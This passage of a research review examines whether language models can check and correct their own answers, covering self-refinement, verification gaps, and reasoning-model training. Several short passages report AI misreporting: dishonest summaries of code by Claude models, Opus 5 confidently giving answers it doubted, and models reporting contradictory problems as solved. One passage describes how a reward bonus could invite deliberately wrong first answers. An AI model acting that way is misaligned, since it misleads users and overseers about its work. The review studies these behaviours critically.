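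*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested 11 correction methods, including some that used search or code execution, on reasoning and programming tasks. In Chain-of-Verification, which uses no outside help, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and revises the draft. This method raised average accuracy across several models from 86.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 79.3% on MATH, a harder set of problems.

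For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they also found that this method corrected 40.8% of wrong answers overall and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. At those rates, accuracy would stay the same for a model that started with about 84% of its answers right. The table below applies this break-even rule to their rates for three tests to estimate the effect at Claude's starting accuracy. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AQUA contains algebra problems.

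| Test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

On HotpotQA, the method corrected wrong answers at its highest rate and changed right answers to wrong ones at its lowest rate, yet it would have barely raised accuracy. The estimates assume that the measured rates apply to Claude's first answers. Even if they are only rough, they suggest that self-correction will tend to look good on benchmarks where models score badly.

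### Answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues argue that the task matters more than any general ability to self-correct. Besides the Boolean formulas, they used three word games, the 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The model answered and then revised its answer in every task, but for BBEH and HLE it wrote a separate critique before revising.

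The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of all answers that went from wrong to right, and the second is the percentage of all answers that went from right to wrong.

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas | 32.5 / 2.1 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 22.6 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| BBEH, open answers | 12.7 / 4.1 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 1.8 / 0.4 |
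| BBEH, multiple choice | 8.5 / 9.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 4.0 / 2.9 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.0 / 6.0 | 11.0 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

The Gemini Pro column combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro for the formulas and BBEH and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

On the formulas, the models changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues report that revision removed an average of 66% of the original errors. The accuracies in their results give about 68% if each model counts equally, or 57% if all errors are pooled. On BBEH and HLE, revision changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong, and two of the five models lost accuracy on the multiple-choice half of BBEH.

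On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11.0% of questions correctly, then changed its answer from right to wrong on 8.5% of questions, losing about three quarters of its right answers. Its revised answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% of the time when the first had been wrong, so the revision was close to a fresh guess. Accuracy still rose to 13.5%, because the model had far more wrong answers to fix than right ones to spoil.

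To test their explanation, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each kind of BBEH puzzle was to verify. The rank correlation between these ratings and the average gain from revision was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Puzzles about who is telling the truth gained 13.4 points, while film recommendations, for which there is little to check, lost 4.3. But the fit was loose. Zebra puzzles, in which one works out who lives in which house from clues, had the largest gain, 16.2 points, despite a below-average verifiability rating. The need for long reasoning also predicted gains, with a correlation of 0.54.

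In Codenames, one of the word games, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to certain words and away from others, and no clue is simply right or wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues call this over-revision. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also changed most of its clues (85.0%), but its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

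These experiments compare revision with a single first answer, so they don't show whether two or three fresh attempts would have done as well with the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues might also object to the prompts for the formulas. The first prompt was a request for values that satisfy every condition, and only the second included an instruction to check the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure that the second prompt added no facts about the problem, but some of the gain may come from that instruction, which could have been in the first prompt.

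A model can fail to check its answers even when checking is easy, and revising them can then lower its accuracy. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can test a solution in seconds. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, applied Self-Refine to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the game fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. Revision changed 5.1% of all answers from wrong to right and 37.8% from right to wrong.

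Wan and colleagues got better results with a method that doesn't ask the model to criticize its answer. The model first restates the problem as a general template, listing its variables and constraints, then solves it again using the template. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 38.8% to 87.8% on the Game of 24, and DeepSeek-R1's from 84.7% to 85.7%. These gains may come more from a better way of solving the problem than from catching errors, and a fair test would also provide the template before the first attempt.

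### When the scorer cannot read the answer

Some apparent corrections don't involve any change in the model's answer. A scoring program searches the model's text for a final answer and marks the response wrong if it finds none. If a model works out the right answer but reaches its length limit before writing it in the expected form, a complete second response raises the score as though the model had corrected a mistake. The score falls if the first response is complete and the second is cut off before the answer.

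In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated changes in whether an answer was readable from changes between two readable answers. They tested models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and two much larger models. In 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability affected the score more than changes in the answer did. Changing the prompt could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain for the same model and task, while the effect of real changes in the answer stayed small.

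They then forced the models to state an answer in a readable form from reasoning the models had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the effect of real changes. The smallest models often changed their answers, frequently for the worse. The two largest showed no net gain or loss from real changes in any of five tests, even though one score rose by 27.5 points. Those five tests were small and could have missed a modest effect.

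Some of the more dramatic reported gains look doubtful. In Zhang's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revising its answers. In the benchmark by Tie and colleagues, the same model scored 81.6% on questions from GSM8K without any revision. The prompt, the length limit or the scoring must have lowered its first score in Zhang's test, and even its revised answers fell far short of what the model could do.

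The 18.9-point average gain that Tie and colleagues found on GPQA with Chain-of-Verification has a similar weakness. The models' average starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's usual four-option form. On GSM8K, asking the models to reason step by step gave 92.0%, almost the same as the 92.2% from Chain-of-Verification. But step-by-step prompting does not explain every gain, since on MATH it lowered the average score from 75.1% to 72.6%, while Self-Refine raised it to 81.8%.

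### Telling the model that it was wrong

Other experiments use the answer key to pick out a model's wrong answers and ask it to correct only those. This isolates the ability to repair an error, but it doesn't show whether revision would help in practice, where the model could also change right answers to wrong ones.

Li used this design and found that DeepSeek's chat model solved 94.0% of the mathematics problems and fixed 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. The weaker GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 27% and 29% of theirs. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. When the models classified their own mistakes, 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors, while 77% of DeepSeek's were errors in logic or in understanding the problem.

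The idea is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other models' rates. The break-even rule is a firmer reason to expect less from revision in a strong model. Spoiling just five of its 470 right answers, about 1%, would have cancelled DeepSeek's five repairs. GPT-3.5 would have had to spoil 45 of its 332 right answers, nearly 14%, to lose its gain.

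In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight small models their own reasoning and the right answer after each wrong answer. The model then had to write itself a hint that did not give the answer away, and try the problem again with that hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot find its error when it knows the right answer is unlikely to find it otherwise. That seems right, but the experiment also requires the model to explain the error in a useful hint without naming the answer. A model might find its error and still write a poor hint. It might also do better when it revises its old solution directly, as the models in Li's study did. The models in the experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

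*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. A typical example says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Three language models graded the new questions. The model that wrote them then reflected on any that had failed and tried to replace them.

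The pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1% when the models replaced their failed questions, but most of the gain could have come from simply having another try. About 27% of the replacements passed (21.1% of all questions, out of the 77.0% that had failed), which is little better than the 23% for first attempts. In 97 of 120 cases, the model repeated the type of fault that had made the original question fail, such as copying a known puzzle. Some repetition would occur by chance if one type of fault were very common, but the models had just written themselves advice on avoiding the problem, and it usually did not work.

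The graders agreed only moderately with human judges, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

### What changes with stronger models

Stronger models usually gain less from being asked to check their answers. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini Pro improved on every test, but by only 1.4 points on the open BBEH questions, where it started at 80.9%. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its starting score on most tasks. They suggest that it already checks its work while producing the first answer, as models trained in long reasoning often do, so a second check would mostly repeat the first. The break-even rule would also predict small gains when starting scores are high, so these results do not show how much each explanation contributes.

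All these experiments used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Developers' own reports on newer models cover the related question of whether a model admits to doubts and faults it knows about. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often.

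The trend looks better for computer code. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the models' system card, Claude Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its code 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's test, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Honest summaries make it easier for a person or another program to step in. But these rates don't measure how many bugs a model finds, because a model can honestly omit a bug it never noticed.

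## Are models better at judging answers than at producing them?

To revise an answer, a model must judge its first attempt and then write a better one. To test judging alone, researchers have a model answer the same question many times. They then discard the answers a verifier rejects and check whether the remaining ones are more accurate than the full set. The model doesn't rewrite any answers, so any gain in accuracy comes from the judging.

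### How to measure the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this gain a formal definition. Let J(*f*) be the average accuracy of a generator *f* over a set of questions. A verifier *g* scores each answer, and the score determines how much weight the answer gets. The generation-verification gap is the difference that the weights make:

*gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)*

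If the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the weights are 1 and 0, so reweighting keeps only the accepted answers. When *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains from judging its own answers.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right four times. It then reviews the ten answers and accepts three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 40% across all ten answers and 60% among the five it accepted, so the gap is 20 points.

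A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain and averages the results. In the example, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is 33%. If it gets nine of ten answers right on another question and rejects only the wrong one, the gap is 10 points but the relative gap is 100%. Over the two questions, the average gap is 15 points and the average relative gap is 67%.

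If all ten answers to a question are wrong, the gap is zero no matter how well the verifier judges them. Lu and colleagues use a measure that pools the accepted answers from all questions, so a verifier also gets credit for rejecting wrong answers to questions that the generator never gets right.

### The first systematic measurement

Song and colleagues collected 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model judge its own answers. They used base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They tested several ways of judging. In one, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10. In a third, the model compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

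The table gives results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, when the filter kept answers that scored at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% |
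| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% |

Song and colleagues report that, with a suitable judging method, the relative gap grows steadily with training computation. The trend is clear here despite a dip at 7 billion parameters. The ordinary gap shows no such trend and stays at around two points from 4 billion parameters upward, so the larger models, which made fewer errors, removed a bigger share of them.

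The trend also depended on how the models judged. When the filter kept the 20% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct", the 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.4 points and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.6. When the models gave scores instead, the most common score was 10 for every model whose scores the researchers plotted, so the filter had little basis for choosing between answers.

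The paper also concludes that small models cannot improve themselves in this way. It names three that lacked a positive gap under nearly every method. Its detailed results clearly support this for only one of them, the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. The smallest Qwen-2 model had a positive gap under seven of the eight settings, though four of those gaps were below one point.

In a separate test, the researchers varied the generator and the verifier independently. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, presumably because larger generators' mistakes were harder to spot.

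The gain from filtering also depended on the kind of question. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points from filtering. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised its score from 8.8% to 25.8%, but most of the other models gained little or nothing. Sudoku is a standard example of a problem where checking is easier than solving, in the sense of P versus NP, but a model still has to be able to carry out the check.

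Song and colleagues then trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers the models had accepted and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at a question, the trained model was less likely than the original to get at least one right.

A further test on the 7-billion-parameter model suggests why. Its answers lost variety when the researchers filtered them using the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier, but not when they filtered them with the true labels. An imperfect verifier accepts some wrong answers, and training then makes the generator more likely to give them. Both models then share the error, and further rounds of the same process cannot remove it.

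### Newer models gain less from judging themselves

In a study of 37 models and nine kinds of task, Lu and colleagues measured the gains from judging answers for newer models, including some that had learned to reason at length before answering. Models gained least when they judged their own answers, and more accurate models did not gain more. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, the strongest in the study, gained very little.

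This seems to contradict the scaling result, but the earlier study used older base models. When Song and colleagues tried two families of assistant-trained Qwen models, they found no scaling either. Lu and colleagues favour the explanation Tie and colleagues gave for DeepSeek-V3, that newer models already check their work while answering. To test it, they searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is a crude test, since a model can write "let me check" without checking, and these families differ in many other ways.

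A comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training gives more direct evidence. The training made them much better at solving problems, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-verification. One would expect this if the models already catch the easy errors during their first attempt, because the remaining errors are the ones their way of checking tends to miss.

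Gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and Boolean formulas than for knowledge questions. Matrix multiplication was among the tasks with smaller gains, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. Freivalds' test does provide a shortcut for large matrices, but a model would have to apply it unprompted.

### Facts, computation and taste

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre argue in *The Future of Facts* (2026) that researchers have used one name for several gaps between judging answers and producing them. They call a gap computational when finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as in Sudoku. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it when someone mentions it. An aesthetic gap appears when a model can tell that another model's writing is better than its own but cannot write as well. Aesthetic gaps are the hardest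 to measure because there is no agreed standard of correctness.

Facts are the easiest to study under controlled conditions because researchers can invent them and know exactly how often a model has seen them. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, including that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. As training went on, they asked the models to name the cure and to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure.

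All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, they recognised the cure at rates well above chance but could almost never name it. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never closed for one small model, Phi-4 Mini. The usual measure of training progress fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then trained the models further on about a thousand sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to verify those facts, which they had also learned more quickly, declined more slowly and levelled off well above zero.

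In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer instead of the old one, but accepted both when asked to verify them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The training sentences contained the new fact but no statement that the old one was false, and most real updates reach a model the same way. A model in this state would approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give.

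The false claims in these experiments may have been fairly easy to reject. For one type, the model had to judge whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, which it could do from what it already knew about malaria. Claims that swapped one invented disease for another would have been a harder test of whether the model had learned the right pairing.

### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models had seen, so they used public records that get different amounts of coverage. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They also asked the models to judge the true value and a slightly altered one. The models could do neither task for the oldest and least covered events. With more coverage, they could verify answers but not produce them,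 and for the best-covered events they could do both.

The table shows averages over the three sets of records, with the models set to low reasoning effort. For comparison, the last column shows the judging accuracy, calculated from the first column, that a model would have if it judged correctly wherever it could produce the answer and flipped a coin everywhere else.

| Model | Produces the value | Accepts the true value | Rejects the altered value | Judging accuracy | Accuracy with coin flips |
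|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |

Davidson and colleagues report the gap as judging accuracy minus producing accuracy, which gives 28 points for GPT 5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By that measure GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap, 39 points, although it produced no correct values and judged less accurately than chance. The subtraction gives judging a large advantage because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on a basketball score. Except for nano, the models judged about as well as the coin-flipping comparison predicts, so on average these figures give little evidence that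 the models recognised values they could not produce.

Models may still be better at judging some facts than at producing them, even if the averages don't show it. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, so its judging accuracy was 84%. It would have reached 75% by judging correctly the half it could produce and guessing on the rest. This fits the results for the invented facts, where a model needed less exposure to recognise a fact than to produce it.

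Judging answers can still leave a question unresolved. Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of those games and ask GPT 5.4 to judge both scores. Assuming the two verdicts are independent, Davidson and colleagues calculate that the model would accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. It would accept both or neither in more than a quarter of cases.

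Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not help much. The model still produced 45% of the values. When judging, it accepted more values of both kinds, true (90% instead of 82%) and altered (39% instead of 36%), and its discrimination factor stayed at about 2.3.

Tests on a fourth set of records, the weekly Billboard song chart, showed traces of the multi-verse state. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

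These results seem to conflict with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts were so well covered that models had become as good at producing them as at judging them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the best Qwen-2 model's accuracy of 41%, unless the model had learned some of the facts thoroughly and others not at all. The two studies also measured different things, since Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the false ones. A model that has learned a false answer will tend both to produce it and to accept it, but it may easily reject someone else's mistake.

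### When models produce what they cannot judge

Other studies found that models produced good answers but judged answers poorly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each task had two versions, one that required writing an answer and one that required choosing the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them.

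The paradox is that a model judges worse than a person who writes equally well, which can be true even if the model judges better than it writes. The study also shows how much judging accuracy depends on the wrong options. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% when the wrong options were off topic and 19% when they were subtly wrong.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the models it tested were worse at judging answers than at producing them. GPT-4 answered 88% of 905 trivia questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly only 80% of the time. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 79% and 62%. PaLM-2 was the exception, with 66% and 70%. Most of the shortfall came from judging Vicuna-13b, a weaker model whose answers were often wrong or badly formed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the stronger models'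 answers about as accurately as they answered the questions themselves.

On questions it had itself answered correctly, GPT-3.5 accepted 221 of the 323 wrong answers it judged, or 68%. GPT-4 accepted only 20% of wrong answers on questions it had answered correctly, but it also rejected 21% of right ones. Both models could produce the correct answers but did not reliably use them when judging.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven models defined concepts such as "slant rhyme" correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them. After a correct definition, the models were better at classifying examples than at producing them, although the reported failure rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for producing appear to show the reverse. The classification figure is doubled so that pure guessing scores 1, and the actual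 error rate was about 27%. GPT-4o shows the same gap in the paper's opening illustration, where it explains a rhyme scheme, writes a line that breaks it, and then recognises that the words do not rhyme.

Judging can also require producing something. The clearest way to show a program is wrong is to construct an input on which it fails. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tested whether models could do this for programs that Codeforces, a programming contest site, had rejected. The models often failed, even when they had correct programs for comparison.

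Newer models have a related weakness in that they may notice a problem without acting on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on problems with contradictory facts and found that models could notice the contradiction and still report the problem as solved. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 each returned the numbers that follow from ignoring one of the facts. A verifier that works this way would detect the error and still accept the answer.

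### Why a positive gap does not make a verdict reliable

A verifier has a positive gap, on average, if it accepts right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones. Suppose that half of a model's answers to each question are right, and that its verifier accepts 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 30 right and 25 wrong. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50% to just 54.5%, and 44% of the rejected answers are right.

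A model's verdicts can be unreliable even when the gap is large. On Sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model, yet about three quarters of the solutions that passed were wrong. The gap measures improvement over the starting point, but a user who sees a single approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are right.

A simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) illustrates the same point for verifiers that give scores. The verifier's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of the answers. Keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers achieved 50.2% of the gain possible with a perfect verifier. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, a verifier with that correlation picks the better of two random answers only two times in three, but its mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

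An average also covers questions of very different difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers recognised right answers less often on hard problems, and rejected wrong answers less often when a strong model had written them. In some cases, including those with strong generators, GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. A verifier's measured gap may therefore shrink on harder questions or with a stronger generator, where a reliable check would be most useful.

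Asking the same verifier again is unlikely to help much. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each answer in a set 64 times. For most answers, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time. A verifier that has missed an error once will probably miss it again, much as repeating Freivalds' test with the same vector gives the same result.

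## Can a model be trained to catch its own errors while it reasons?

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and these often contain remarks such as "wait, let me check", even when users haven't asked for them. The models learn to do this in training, where a program marks their answers right or wrong.

### Where "wait, let me check" comes from

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version used by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program checked final answers to mathematics problems against the known answers and ran code against test cases. The model received rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, but not for the content of its reasoning.

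The training algorithm then compares each response with the others in its group:

*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words in the right responses more probable and the words in the wrong ones less probable. If three of the right responses and three of the wrong ones contain a recheck, the net effect on rechecking is 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5. Rechecking becomes more common because a larger share of the right responses contain it. If all 16 responses are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

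DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition math problems, during reinforcement learning. By the end, it used reflective words five to seven times as often, with a sudden jump in its use of "wait". But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the base model already wrote "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning, so the training strengthened an existing behavior. More reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy in the trained model.

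The training reward is external feedback, even though the finished model works without it. Huang and colleagues objected to using answer keys during the test. This model has no answer key during the test, so any correction it makes then is intrinsic. It may have learned which steps are worth rechecking, but it has no outside information about whether its current answer is right.

### Training the second attempt

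An earlier method, SCoRe, trained models to revise a finished answer. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before this training, the model's accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers.

Training on examples of successful corrections did not stop accuracy from falling when the model revised its answers. It fell from 55.4% to 41.2% because the examples never showed the model leaving a right answer alone. With such examples added, revision raised accuracy by 0.4 points. In another version, trained on pairs of wrong and right answers, revision raised it by 1.8 points. This version got better at fixing the original model's mistakes, but training had also changed which mistakes it made.

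Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts failed for a different reason. The model could earn full reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it, so it learned to stop changing its answers.

SCoRe uses two stages to avoid this. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. This leaves it plenty of mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus:

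*bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)*

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which retrained SCoRe as a baseline for newer methods, set α to 10. At that setting, changing a wrong answer to a right one scores 11, keeping a right answer scores 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −9. In theory, a model could score higher by learning to give a wrong first answer and then correct it. Kumar and colleagues' results show no sign of this, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

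After SCoRe training, revision raised accuracy on MATH from 60.0% to 64.4%. The paper's main reported gain, 15.6 points, is the difference between this 4.4-point rise and the 11.2 points that the original model lost when it revised. The share of all answers that revision changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points, while the share it changed from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Corrections contributed more on a programming test, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro and revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

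With SCoRe, revising answers also raised accuracy more than sampling extra ones when the total number of responses was the same. A majority vote among 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 fresh answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. Training a model only to get its first answer right did not teach it to revise well. Its accuracy fell from 61.8% on the first answer to 59.4% after revision.

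### What rechecking adds

Later reasoning models recheck their work within a single response. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this rechecking in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks and used another model to find every point where a trace reached a candidate answer. Human reviewers checked a sample of these points and agreed with 94% of them. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

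Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure makes rechecking look less useful than it is, because most first answers were already right and the model can confirm the same answer several times in one trace. In another experiment, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector identified a first answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. By that measure, reflection had removed about a fifth of the errors while using 43% more tokens. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since the detector may sometimes have stopped the model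 too early.

Surprisingly, reflection in the training data mainly improved models' first answers. Kang and colleagues took traces that had reached the right answer more than six times and cut them off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer. They then trained two small models on each version, using the same number of tokens. The models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. Whether the training traces contained real corrections or only confirmations made no clear difference.

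Reinforcement learning gave similar results. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it added 7.7 points through better first answers and 0.1 through reflection. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

These results do not count checks a model makes before its first answer. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model asked for the remainder when 192 is divided by 7 first answered 1, then corrected this to 3. If it had noticed the error before stating an answer, Kang and colleagues would have recorded a right first answer and no correction. Some of the improvement in first answers may come from better checking along the way, but the study cannot separate this from better problem-solving.

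Models keep rechecking answers they have already found partly because their first guess was different. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, made models answer without reasoning and compared these guesses with the answers they reached by reasoning. Where the two differed more, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer. The researchers then deleted the question from one model's input as soon as it had reached an answer. This cut the text that followed by 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

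If a model's immediate guess is usually wrong, a conflict with that guess is a poor reason to doubt its reasoned answer. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's immediate guesses were right 3.3% of the time and its reasoned answers 76.7%. The guesses contain different mistakes from the reasoning, but they are wrong so often that disagreement does little to identify which answers need rechecking.

All this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics. When Weatherhead and colleagues asked models to invent trick questions and replace the faulty ones, those marketed as reasoning models improved no more than the others.

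### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

Rewarding a model for correct final answers has two weaknesses in mathematics. The model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still earn full reward, and many problems ask for a proof, which has no final number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to fix both by training a model to judge proofs.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those that were sound but had minor errors, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The verifier then learned to write a critique of a proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted and expert scores, if it followed the required format.

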